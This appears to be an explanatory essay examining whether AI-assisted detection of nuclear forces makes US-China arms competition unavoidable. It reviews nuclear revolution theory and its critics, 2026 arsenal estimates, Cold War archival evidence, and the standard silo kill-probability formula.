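# Does AI-enabled counterforce make US-China nuclear competition unavoidable despite economic interdependence?

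## What does the argument claim, and what terms does it depend on?

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, with nuclear or conventional weapons, before the opponent can fire. For much of the nuclear age, many strategists thought such an attack on a major power would fail because some weapons would survive in silos, under the sea or on trucks in forests, and even a few could ruin the attacker. Artificial intelligence may be changing that. Software that analyzes satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals could find missiles that were safe only because they were hidden. The argument is that this prospect makes it impossible for the United States and China to stop competing over nuclear forces, despite the trade between them.

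China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2019, and Washington is planning an enormous missile shield. The argument would explain why they compete this way even though they have the world's two largest economies, trade heavily with each other, and could each devastate the other with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear revolution theory* is the view that countries able to do such damage to each other are secure and should compete much less. *Just Like Yesterday New Critiques of the Nuclear Revolution* (2023) lists what the theory's supporters expect: security becomes more abundant, arms races end, and allies and strategic territory matter less. Many people hoped trade would have similar effects.

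In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2021) treat the survival of intense rivalry among nuclear-armed states as the central puzzle of the nuclear age. They explain in a summary for the Statecraft Lab's *Statecraft Series* that nuclear weapons seem to protect any country that has them from the worst threats, such as invasion, and to make victory in war impossible, which leaves it unclear what these states still have to compete for.

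### The vocabulary

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles. Some are in silos, which are reinforced shafts in the ground. Others are on road-mobile launchers, trucks that carry and fire a missile and survive by moving and hiding. The rest are on submarines. The *survivability* of this force is the likelihood that enough of it would survive an attack to retaliate. If enough would, the country has a *second-strike capability*, meaning it can respond to a nuclear attack with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. How much is enough depends on both the damage the surviving missiles could do and how much the attacker would tolerate, but ten missiles aimed at ten cities would probably deter almost any attacker.

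Suppose an attacker targets 100 missiles and has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average ten missiles survive, and the probability of destroying them all is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. If the chance of destroying each missile rises to 99 percent, on average one survives, and the probability of destroying them all is about 37 percent. An attacker who is already good at finding missiles therefore gains far more from the last few points of improvement than from the early ones. However, the assumption of independence is doubtful. If all the missile trucks hide in the same way, an attacker who learns the method may find every one of them, and if the search software has a blind spot, it may miss them all.

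Two countries are in *mutual vulnerability* when each could retaliate devastatingly after the other struck first. The usual example is the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1960s on. Lieber and Press call this condition stalemate. *Damage limitation* is the attempt to escape it by destroying the opponent's weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that the Trump administration plans, is meant to intercept them. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives its estimated cost as $1.2 trillion. The two methods complement each other, because a defence that would fail against 100 missiles might stop the three that a first strike had missed.

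This also creates a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. For example, Washington might build interceptors to defend against North Korea, but Chinese planners would still have to consider how many Chinese missiles those interceptors could stop.

*AI-enabled counterforce* includes using AI directly, to find, track or strike nuclear forces, and indirectly, to speed up the design and production of the sensors and weapons that do so. *Economic interdependence* means trade, investment and supply ties that would hurt both sides if broken. For example, an American carmaker cannot finish its motors without Chinese magnets, and a Chinese factory sells most of its output to an American retailer. If only one side would suffer from a break, the other has leverage, which is different from interdependence.

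### The forces in 2026

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States (Zhang, *China's Nuclear Buildup*, 2026). By January 2026 it had about 620 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, in SIPRI's yearbook, 2026). In July, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues put the total at "approximately 600" (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026).

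The same two analysts lead both estimates, and the SIPRI tables summarise their series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so these are not rival estimates. The gap most likely comes from rounding and from differences in which warheads are counted. SIPRI's 620 includes about 19 warheads that China may have made for missiles not yet in service. Without them the total is 601, and the *Bulletin* estimate separately mentions more warheads in production for future missiles. Nobody outside China knows the number to within twenty. Analysts rely on reports, observations of missile units and bases, and guesses at how much plutonium and enriched uranium China has produced.

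| Estimate for January 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 3,700 | 620 |
| – deployed | 1,770 | about 34 |
| – in storage | 1,930 | 586 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 475 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 6 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 20 |

The figures in the table are Kristensen and Korda's. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, mostly because it has built about 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. But Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to those silos, and they think China normally keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. They attach "considerable uncertainty" to their figure of 34 deployed warheads.

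It is fairly clear that China is expanding its nuclear forces. The US Defense Department projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Zhang cites the department's judgement that China has also begun building a *launch-on-warning* capability, which would let it fire missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the attack lands. SIPRI notes that 1,000 warheads would still be only about a quarter of the current American stockpile.

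No treaty limits any of these forces. New START, a 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia, capped the long-range nuclear weapons that each could deploy. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two without such a limit for the first time in decades. The arms-control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described a stalled process in which Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for a while and Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) reports that in November President Trump was still pressing for a three-way treaty and China was still resisting. The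 difference in arsenal sizes is one of the obstacles.

The expiry of New START freed the United States to respond to China, which was never a party to the treaty. The United States has 1,930 warheads in storage, and Kristensen and Korda think the administration may decide to put some of them back on missiles.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A nuclear force that is survivable today can stop being survivable.
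2. AI makes that loss more likely.
3. A government cannot safely ignore the prospect of losing its ability to retaliate.
4. What it does in response threatens the other side, which then responds in turn.
5. The benefits of trade cannot offset a threat to survival.

Therefore nuclear competition between the United States and China is unavoidable, however much they trade.

No author appears to make the whole argument, so it is best treated as a composite. Lieber and Press come closest in their 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They accept the first four premises in some form and conclude that arms racing "seems nearly inevitable". AI is only one of the technologies they list, along with better sensors, more accurate missiles, cyber operations and submarine hunting. Trade is not part of their argument.

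The argument for the first premise is that countries have protected their nuclear forces through hardening, concealment and sheer numbers, and that all three protections have weakened. Accurate warheads can destroy hardened sites, sensors can find hidden forces, and cuts after the Cold War left fewer targets to hit. History gives the premise some support, but it also shows that countries can fix vulnerable forces. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, describes the Soviet long-range force of 1962 as small and "woefully inadequate" in survivability. By the end of that decade, it roughly matched the American force in numbers and was much harder to destroy. If countries can usually fix exposed forces faster than attackers improve, the premise is true but not very important. The Belfer Center brief partly concedes this, since it predicts that the most powerful countries will keep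 their forces safe while weaker ones with small arsenals struggle. China, with its huge economy and medium-sized arsenal, does not clearly belong in either group.

More recent work also backs the premise about AI. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI "will unavoidably spill over" into nuclear forces, and lists tracking mobile targets, including many missiles and submarines, as one of its major military uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues more generally that a country with an early lead in AI could use it to build better AI and then other technologies, until its rivals' deterrents no longer worked. The worry is also common among Chinese military researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese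 studies found researchers afraid that American AI could help find and strike China's missiles.

Fear of a capability is weak evidence that the capability exists, but the argument may not need it to exist. If Chinese leaders believe that AI will expose their launchers, they have a reason to build more launchers whether or not they are right. The premise therefore has a technical version, that AI will expose the launchers, and a version about belief, that Chinese leaders think it will. Field trials in which decoys, tunnels and jamming repeatedly defeated the search software would count against the technical version. Undermining the version about belief would require showing that Chinese leaders read these studies and were unconcerned, or that they would have built the same force anyway.

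Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI inside nuclear command systems mainly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators. This is mostly irrelevant to the counterforce argument because it concerns how a country runs its own weapons. An intelligence agency could use AI to search for another country's weapons without touching nuclear command systems.

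On whether a government can ignore the danger, Kristensen and Korda say that keeping a secure second strike is perhaps the most important of several reasons why nuclear-armed states modernise, which also include ageing weapons and corporate lobbying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar view by reasoning about AI. If AI-based intelligence can locate warheads and submarines, every nuclear power has to assume a higher risk of losing its forces, and it becomes more likely to fire at the first ambiguous sign of attack. The paper uses this as a reason for countries *not* to race towards advanced AI, so the same premises can also support restraint.

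China's own history complicates this premise. Zhang writes that in the 1980s China had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States and did not rush to get one, because Washington was then close to being an ally. China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. Beijing therefore tolerated nuclear vulnerability to a country that did not look like an enemy. The premise probably needs the words "to an adversary" added to it, which matters because relations between countries can change.

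The fourth premise, that each side's response threatens the other, has the best documented example. Zhang thinks China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it is concerned about American counterforce and missile defences. That expansion then alarmed Washington. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says one of the main obstacles to extending New START is American doubt about whether the US arsenal is large enough given China's build-up. According to SIPRI, nuclear advocates in the United States now want more deployed warheads for the same reason. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which great powers seek security in ways that make everyone less secure.

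Lieber and Press's Belfer Center brief describes another route to nuclear competition, one that does not depend on fear. American forces need good sensors and precise weapons for conventional war, so they will keep improving them whatever Washington decides about nuclear strategy. Those sensors and weapons can also be used to find and destroy nuclear missiles.

The United States, however, has so far responded slowly, at least in warheads. The Biden administration hinted at deploying more, but Kristensen and Korda found no such change under Biden or in the first year of Trump's second term. They estimated that the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads in both January 2025 and January 2026. If that lasted while China went past 1,000 warheads, it would be hard to call the relationship an arms race in numbers, though it could still be one in missile defence. Defensive measures that threaten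 nobody, such as more decoys or deeper tunnels, would also count against the premise if governments chose them over new missiles.

The premise about trade has the weakest support. In the same SIPRI release, Haggag says the old belief in peace through trade has given way to the use of trade, technology and supply chains as weapons. His claim is about how governments now use economic ties, and it does not establish that survival always outweighs them. A study described in Inkstick's *Deep Dive Why the US and China Are Leading the AI Race* counts against the premise. According to the study, the two economies are so entangled that separating them is a policy choice, not an inevitability.

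The premise also confuses two kinds of choice. Any leader would choose national survival over trade, but leaders almost always weigh a small change in the probability of disaster against a fairly certain economic loss, and governments often accept slightly more danger for money. Evidence against the premise would include a clear case of a government holding back a nuclear programme because it feared losing markets, or of leaders trading military advantages for economic ones when the stakes were high.

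Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises describe a pressure to compete, while "unavoidable" requires that nothing can relieve it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that AI could undermine nuclear deterrents, but proposes guarantees built into computing hardware that a state could use to assure others that its AI work will not threaten their deterrents. Perry World House thinks agreements may be more promising where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field, partly because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. Such measures may fail, but the argument needs a sixth premise that they will, and its supporters would have to defend it.

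### What "unavoidable" could mean

On the narrowest reading, "competition" means *arms competition*, in which each side keeps building, improving or deploying nuclear forces and defences partly because the other does. The five premises directly support only this reading. Even then, some competition could be unavoidable while most of its scale is optional. Zhang expects the size of China's build-up to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington chooses to build, and the difference between 700 and 1,500 Chinese warheads matters.

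The argument also depends on where the pressure to compete comes from. A *structural explanation* traces it to the distribution of power and the lack of a world government, so that changing the leaders would change little. Bracken reasons similarly when he says the coming danger has "deeper structural reasons" and does not result from any particular country's policy. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, says that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship. Governments can, at least in principle, narrow those gaps, but they can do little about the lack of a world government. A few years of verified restraint by both sides while the technology kept improving would be strong evidence against the claim that arms competition is unavoidable.

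A broader reading of the claim includes the *wider rivalry* over Taiwan, technology, alliances and markets. For this reading to hold, nuclear insecurity must drive these disputes or at least prolong them. The causation might instead run the other way, with disputes over Taiwan making each side care about the other's missiles. China's calm about American weapons in the 1980s fits that second explanation rather well. If the wider rivalry rose and fell largely independently of the nuclear balance, this reading would fail even if the arms competition continued.

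*War* does not follow from the premises. The Cold War was a long and expensive nuclear competition, yet, as Long notes, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Counterforce could raise or lower the risk. A government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, but Lieber and Press's Belfer Center brief suggests that the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons might deter that enemy from starting a conflict. Nuclear weapons also do not rule out conventional fighting. In May 2025, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to Kristensen and Korda, analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

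## Why do countries with nuclear deterrents still compete for military advantage?

In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on must be to avert them. Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and others later built nuclear revolution theory on this idea. Jervis gave the fullest version in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that because nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, the superpowers should stay at peace and have few crises, and the balance of weapons should have little effect on their political disputes. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Gavin introduces essays by four scholars who reread the book thirty years later and admire it, but disagree about how much of it has held up.

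### What mutual vulnerability should change

The theory depends on a distinction between defence and deterrence. A country defends itself by making an attack hard to carry out, which takes troops, fortifications and room to retreat. It deters by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards, which takes only weapons that will survive the attack. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981) argues that a country relying on deterrence therefore does not need extra territory as a buffer, which removes one old cause of war. It also argues that the superpowers need allies less, because each can use its own resources to balance the other, and that neither has much reason to match the other's arsenal, because a leader who is asking whether a war would destroy two cities or ten has already stopped thinking about running the risk. In later work, which The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*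 reviews sceptically, Waltz wrote that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one".

Waltz also thought that new technology had become less important. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, because battleships fight each other and its guns had a longer range. Missiles do not fight each other in this way, so an old missile can destroy a city however good the enemy's new missiles are, as long as it survives to be launched. The one exception Waltz allowed was a breakthrough in missile defence. He considered survival a much simpler problem than winning a gun battle, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is that simple.

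Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory, explains this confidence in his essay on Jervis. Thermonuclear warheads are enormously destructive, a rich country can afford thousands of them, and a modern society depends on somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets. Suppose a country has 10,000 warheads and needs 200 to get through. An attacker has to destroy 98 percent of them. If the country has only 1,000 warheads, the attacker has to destroy 80 percent, which is still difficult but much easier. Spreading the warheads among silos, trucks and submarines also forces the attacker to solve several different problems at once.

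Governments often worry about a trade deal that benefits a rival more than themselves, because the rival might turn the extra wealth into military power. Avey's review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* explains that this worry should fade under nuclear revolution theory, since a military advantage no longer brings victory. Economic agreements between nuclear rivals should therefore be easier to reach.

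By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but they kept competing for military advantage. Both built more accurate missiles and put several warheads on each one, and the United States also hunted Soviet submarines. In 2002, long after the Soviet collapse, George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 treaty that had restricted missile defences. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, thinks that treaty did more than any other to enshrine mutual vulnerability.

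Supporters of the theory knew that governments were not behaving as it implied they should. Jervis blamed "conventionalization", the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons with ideas from before the nuclear age. Others blamed armed services and weapons manufacturers. They all thought the theory was right about what governments should do and that governments were making a mistake.

### Why Lieber and Press think competition makes sense

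Lieber and Press doubt that leaders would still be competing for military advantage after seventy-five years of nuclear weapons if doing so were a mistake. In their critique of nuclear revolution theory, they argue that mutual vulnerability is hard to reach, that a country can lose it again, and that even while it lasts, countries have to worry about conventional war.

A secure nuclear deterrent is hard to build, and even a superpower like the Soviet Union needed around fifteen years. It tested its first bomb in 1949 but could not count on being able to retaliate until about 1962, according to the chronology in Lieber and Press's book, which Craig and Amadae (2021) set out in a critical review. Mutual assured destruction, the most extreme form of mutual vulnerability, began in 1965. In the early part of those fifteen years, American planners intended to launch an overwhelming first strike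 if the Soviets threatened to attack.

On this view, small arsenals are especially dangerous. Even a few missiles make an enemy cautious in peacetime, but once a war has started, the enemy has a strong reason to destroy them and a fair chance of succeeding. The missiles may therefore attract the attack they were meant to prevent. Lieber and Press make this argument about the Soviet force of the 1950s, and Avey notes that the same logic applies to China's historically small arsenal.

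A country can also lose its second-strike capability as its rival's technology improves. Lieber and Press do not claim that a disarming strike would be easy or appealing, and they expect rich countries to keep their forces survivable, "albeit with considerable cost and effort". But that effort can look like competition, because the rival will see the country adding missiles even if it has to add them just to stay equally safe.

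Countries with nuclear deterrents still have to worry about conventional war. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping said that if both sides had nuclear weapons, perhaps nobody would dare to use them, and that "Conventional war is possible." A country that expects to lose a conventional war may plan to use a few nuclear weapons to stop the fighting, which Lieber and Press call coercive nuclear escalation. This requires a larger and more varied arsenal and a command system that keeps working during a war, and the opponent will want ways to defeat the plan. Allies and bases also still matter because they help decide who wins the conventional war.

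Some of Lieber and Press's evidence for this is weak. They point out that Egypt and Syria attacked nuclear-armed Israel and that Argentina tried to take the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain. Craig and Amadae reply that the theory is about major wars between nuclear powers, and none of those attackers had nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press agree that no two nuclear-armed states have fought a major war.

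Glaser raises an objection that matters more for China and the United States. Lieber and Press expect any country that can escape mutual vulnerability to try, because countries have always tried to destroy whatever threatens them. Glaser answers that a rational government can instead protect its own ability to retaliate and leave its rival's alone. He thinks this will often be the better choice, because a country that can only partly disarm its rival remains highly vulnerable and gains little bargaining power. If he is right, rational governments might compete only by protecting their own weapons, with better tunnels and quieter submarines. That competition would be much milder than one in which each side hunts for the other's missiles.

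### What the archives contain about the late Cold War

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) tests these ideas on the years 1969 to 1979, when both superpowers already had huge arsenals and, according to the theory, should have relaxed. Green read about 20,000 pages of documents, largely from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) debate the book with him in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*.

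Green thinks that the nuclear balance was delicate: small technical changes could make the outcome of a war much less certain. The word comes from Albert Wohlstetter's essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at RAND in the late 1950s, which warned that deterrence "is not automatic". Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, such as surviving the attack and getting through the enemy's defences, and said there was no value in clearing only some of them. Green thinks partial success can still bring an advantage. If the United States learned to track Soviet submarines but could not destroy every Soviet missile in a silo, it could not disarm the Soviet Union. But Soviet leaders would still worry, spend money on the problem and perhaps behave more cautiously, while America's allies would feel safer.

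The Americans had some grounds for thinking they were making progress. A former senior intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". In 1972 the National Security Council's staff found that improvements to Minuteman, an American land-based missile, could leave the Soviets with only 35 intercontinental missiles after a strike. In 1976 a State Department assessment estimated that by the mid-1980s, when the United States expected to have its planned MX missile, an American first strike could destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads. The assessment described this as reasonably close to a disarming strike.

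However, a later US intelligence review put the Soviet strategic force of the late 1970s at over 7,000 weapons, a tenth of which is over 700. Some of those would have malfunctioned, and Soviet commanders might have been unable to order a launch. But 700 is still well above the few hundred targets that Glaser estimates a society depends on. So what the State Department called nearly disarming would probably still have left both countries vulnerable to each other.

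Soviet planners were more pessimistic about their own forces. Austin Long's essay for Gavin's roundtable quotes a 1980s memorandum in which a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry estimated that the rocket forces could hit 80 targets in retaliation, rising to 100 by 1995 and 150 by 2000, against a requirement of 200. Long takes this as evidence that some Soviet officials doubted their second strike. That doubt depended heavily on the requirement, since 80 nuclear strikes would have been by far the worst disaster in American history, and the adviser expected the number to grow. The estimate also left out submarines, because it covered only the rocket forces.

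The fear still seems to have been real. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, ordered the KGB to watch for signs of a surprise attack. When his predecessor died in November 1982, Soviet officers worried about who now had the authority to order retaliation. The Soviets eventually deployed Perimetr, a semi-automatic system. Once leaders had switched it on, it could release nuclear weapons under certain conditions without a further order. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, said his country could not match the quality of American weapons "for a generation or two" because it was far behind in computing. Chinese researchers who now worry about American AI have a similar concern, although China is a much stronger technological competitor than the Soviet Union was.

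### How domestic politics shaped the race

Green thinks that what the superpowers built depended on both delicacy and what he calls *constitutional fitness*, a government's domestic ability to compete in a particular way. The United States was better at developing advanced technology, while the Soviet Union was better at extracting resources from its society for weapons. Washington therefore had a reason to limit the number of weapons through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks while racing to improve their quality. This would explain why the same governments pursued both arms control and counterforce. Green found a conversation in which the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

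The best test case is the missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Banning these missiles early would have slowed the race considerably, because each one could threaten several silos. Glaser thinks the US military helped prevent a ban. Any treaty needed Senate approval, and presidents thought they needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to get it. The chief American negotiator later recalled that limiting these missiles could have ended the military's support for the talks.

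Green replies that the documents support a different explanation. A ban would have required the United States to stop testing first, and Nixon's officials feared that Congress would never let them resume, even if the Soviets cheated. Green also notes that President Carter refused to promise the Joint Chiefs anything in return for their support of the next agreement, and that the Air Force under Carter was willing to give up almost all of its ability to destroy hardened targets if it could keep a new bomber.

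Green's evidence is better because it consists of records from the time, while Glaser relies on a memoir and some second-hand accounts. But both attribute the failure to American domestic politics. With a different Congress or less powerful Joint Chiefs, the two countries might have banned these missiles even if the Soviet threat had been the same.

### Does persistence show that competition was rational?

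Craig and Amadae object that Lieber and Press infer that nuclear competition was rational from the fact that it lasted for decades. They call this reasoning circular, because it means no long-lasting policy could ever count as a mistake. Their counterexamples are the United States' thirty-year refusal to recognise communist China and its decade of war in Vietnam. US officials defended both policies on strategic grounds, but historians mostly regard the first as a mistake that came from domestic politics, and the second is now widely seen as a disaster. Craig and Amadae argue only that Lieber and Press have not ruled out other explanations for the nuclear competition, such as the influence of weapons companies or the military. They do not claim that these caused it, which they say would be very hard to prove.

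American military planners prepared to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War. But when war looked possible in the Berlin and Cuban crises, presidents made major concessions despite an enormous lead in nuclear weapons. The theory that nuclear superiority does not matter therefore seems to describe leaders in a crisis much better than it describes weapons programmes in peacetime.

Green's archival work partly answers the charge of circularity by providing evidence of motives that is separate from the behaviour itself. The documents show civilian leaders repeatedly choosing counterforce, so it is hard to argue that generals forced it on them. They provide less evidence on whether the choice made sense. Glaser finds strikingly few passages in which American officials argued that the new weapons would undermine the Soviet ability to destroy the United States. He also notes that these officials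 treated Soviet counterforce as a worrying sign while leading the counterforce race themselves. Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese nuclear strategy, adds that the leaders never explained how a bigger arsenal would help in a crisis if the Soviets could still destroy several American cities.

Green replies that much of the relevant analysis remains secret, and that an official who openly proposed undermining the Soviet deterrent would have risked a leak and a fight with Congress. He also says his critics apply a double standard. If generals had forced counterforce on reluctant presidents, the records should contain complaints from those presidents, but such complaints are largely missing.

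The history supports different explanations for why the two superpowers competed. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about their ability to retaliate, and they competed largely to protect it. The United States had much less to fear, since Green himself finds that its missile submarines were highly survivable and faced no known future threat. Washington competed mostly because it thought it could gain something, such as more confident allies or a Soviet Union that had to spend more on defence. Those may have been good reasons, but the composite argument rests on a different one, that a government cannot safely ignore a threat to its second strike. That premise fits Moscow fairly well in the late Cold War, but it is a poor explanation of Washington's behaviour.

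The success of US competition with the Soviet Union does not show that the policy was wise, either. Long estimates that by the early 1980s the Soviet Union was spending 16 to 25 percent of its economic output on the competition, compared with at most 7 or 8 percent for the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev responded to the prospect of losing with risky reforms at home. Long acknowledges that a more hawkish leader might have chosen differently, "perhaps disastrously". If the US policy worked because Gorbachev was unusually restrained, it may still have been too risky.

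China is a further problem for the argument from persistence. For decades it kept a small force for retaliation and made little attempt to match the superpowers. Cunningham remarked in the 2021 roundtable that a book testing the theory on China would probably be titled *The Revolution that Succeeded*. If long persistence proves that a policy is rational, Chinese restraint was as rational as American competition. Lieber and Press would then have to explain why the same pressures produced such different policies.

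Green admits that his theory cannot explain China's behaviour during the Cold War, but he says it does explain the current build-up. He accepts that the theory is wrong about China if Beijing stops well short of being able to destroy the United States as a society. In 2021, he thought most specialists expected China to stop well short of that. China has kept building since then, which so far fits Green's theory better than the specialists' expectation, but does not yet show that his explanation of the build-up is correct.

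### Competition without war

Avey's review is mostly about a tension in the new critiques. Lieber and Press, Green and the other critics accept that nuclear weapons make major war less likely, but they dispute so much of the rest of the theory that it is unclear why this part should still hold. If forces are fragile and an advantage is worth having, one might expect a nuclear power to use its advantage at some point.

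Avey's answer is *inadvertent escalation*, nuclear use that senior leaders did not intend. In a crisis, a country with a fragile force puts it on alert to protect it. More people then handle ready weapons under stress, and each side may misread what the other is doing. Leaders who see this happening become frightened and back away. President Kennedy reacted this way during the Cuban missile crisis, when he learned that an American spy plane had strayed into Soviet territory. On this account, the fragility that drives an arms race in peacetime also discourages leaders from fighting.

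The one clear exception is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, the only war between two nuclear powers in a widely used dataset. Avey argues that it supports the explanation, because the location of the fighting, the two sides' communications and India's control over its weapons all kept the risk of an accident low. India also avoided widening the war, which would have raised that risk. One case is not much evidence, and a safeguard that depends on leaders being frightened in time is not very reassuring. But the explanation does account for how intense arms competition can coexist with an absence of major war.

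Avey also finds that the pressure to compete varies widely. Britain and France have kept comparatively modest forces, roughly as nuclear revolution theory suggests. The United States has competed hardest, even though it is the nuclear power whose homeland is safest from conventional attack. This is hard to explain if danger drives competition. The most likely explanation is that Washington promised to protect allies thousands of miles away and wanted a nuclear force that would make those promises believable.

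### How structural are the two explanations?

Lieber and Press's explanation is structural. They assume that every country is in constant danger because there is no world government, so countries in the same position with the same technology should behave in much the same way.

Waltz started from almost the same assumptions as Lieber and Press but reached the opposite conclusion about arms racing. He too thought that states have to provide for their own security because there is no world government, and he concluded that a second-strike capability would provide it cheaply. Much of his disagreement with Lieber and Press is therefore about how easily a nuclear force can survive, a technical question that the lack of a world government doesn't settle. Lieber and Press's position becomes much stronger if AI makes mobile missiles easy to find, and Waltz's becomes much stronger if it doesn't.

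In Green's account, domestic politics also shapes nuclear competition. Cunningham compares the delicate balance to the engine of that competition and domestic politics to its brakes. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate pushes every nuclear power to compete, but domestic institutions affect how hard each one competes and whether it prefers better weapons, more weapons or a treaty. Green calls the Cold War race a rational response to uncertainty, but also writes that "many alternative choices were possible, or even superior".

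Green also agrees that America's worldwide commitments are a cause of nuclear competition, and Avey considers where those commitments come from. One possibility, close to John Mearsheimer's realism, is that any country that dominates its own region will try to dominate in nuclear weapons too. A stronger China would then probably follow the American example. Another is that the commitments come from a liberal political tradition that makes Americans feel unsafe in an illiberal world. China does not share that tradition, so it would have one less reason to compete as the United States has.

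## How would a country find and destroy nuclear weapons, and what does AI add?

Whether Waltz or Lieber and Press are right about China depends on what an attacker would have to do to stop it from retaliating. In an 80,000 Hours podcast published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a country's second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons, disable the command networks that would carry the order to fire them, or intercept the missiles after launch.

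AI could help directly with all three by interpreting intelligence faster than people can. It could also help indirectly by making the weapons and sensors cheaper, though this idea is newer and more speculative.

### Silos

A missile silo is easy to find because it shows up in satellite pictures and never moves. It is protected by *hardening*, reinforced concrete and steel that shield the missile unless a warhead explodes very close by, so an attacker mainly needs accuracy.

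Two distances matter. The lethal radius is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the target, and the median miss distance is the radius of the circle around the target that half of all shots land in. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a tutorial from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the textbook formula:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)^2)

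If the lethal radius equals the miss distance, the warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo. The chance rises to 94 percent if the lethal radius is twice the miss distance, and falls to 16 percent if it is half. The formula assumes that shots scatter evenly around the target and that a warhead either destroys the silo or leaves it unharmed. Washburn admits that this all-or-nothing assumption is often unrealistic, but says practically all analysis depends on it.

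Accuracy matters much more than explosive power because the formula squares the ratio, and the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Doubling the yield multiplies the exponent by about 1.6, while halving the miss distance multiplies it by four. In Washburn's example, a one-megaton warhead with a median miss of a quarter of a nautical mile has a 49 percent chance of destroying a hardened target. With a median miss of a full nautical mile, it would take sixteen such warheads to have the same chance.

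American missiles have become much more accurate since the Cold War. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives a miss distance of 183 metres for the most advanced US ballistic missile of the mid-1980s, 90 to 120 metres for US missiles in 2010, and about 60 metres after recent upgrades. To get the last figure, Press counts a new fuze, which adjusts the height at which the warhead explodes, as equal to a 40 percent improvement in accuracy. For a warhead with an illustrative lethal radius of 180 metres, the formula gives a kill probability of 49 percent at a miss distance of 183 metres, 79 percent at 120 metres and 99.8 percent at 60 metres.

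Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy, and this trend is central to their case. According to their Belfer Center brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. They credit better missile guidance and better methods for determining a submarine's position. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), a news report from just before publication, put the modern figure at 80 percent. The difference may come from how missiles that break down in flight were counted, and it hardly affects the conclusion.

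Accuracy also makes it easier to fire several warheads at one silo. Cold War planners worried about *fratricide*, in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next. Ludvik's *Article Review 88* (2017) explains that in Lieber and Press's model, about a quarter of the land-based warheads of 1985 and almost all the submarine warheads would have exploded off target. Modern warheads in the same model either break down or hit, so a third warhead can make up for two that broke down.

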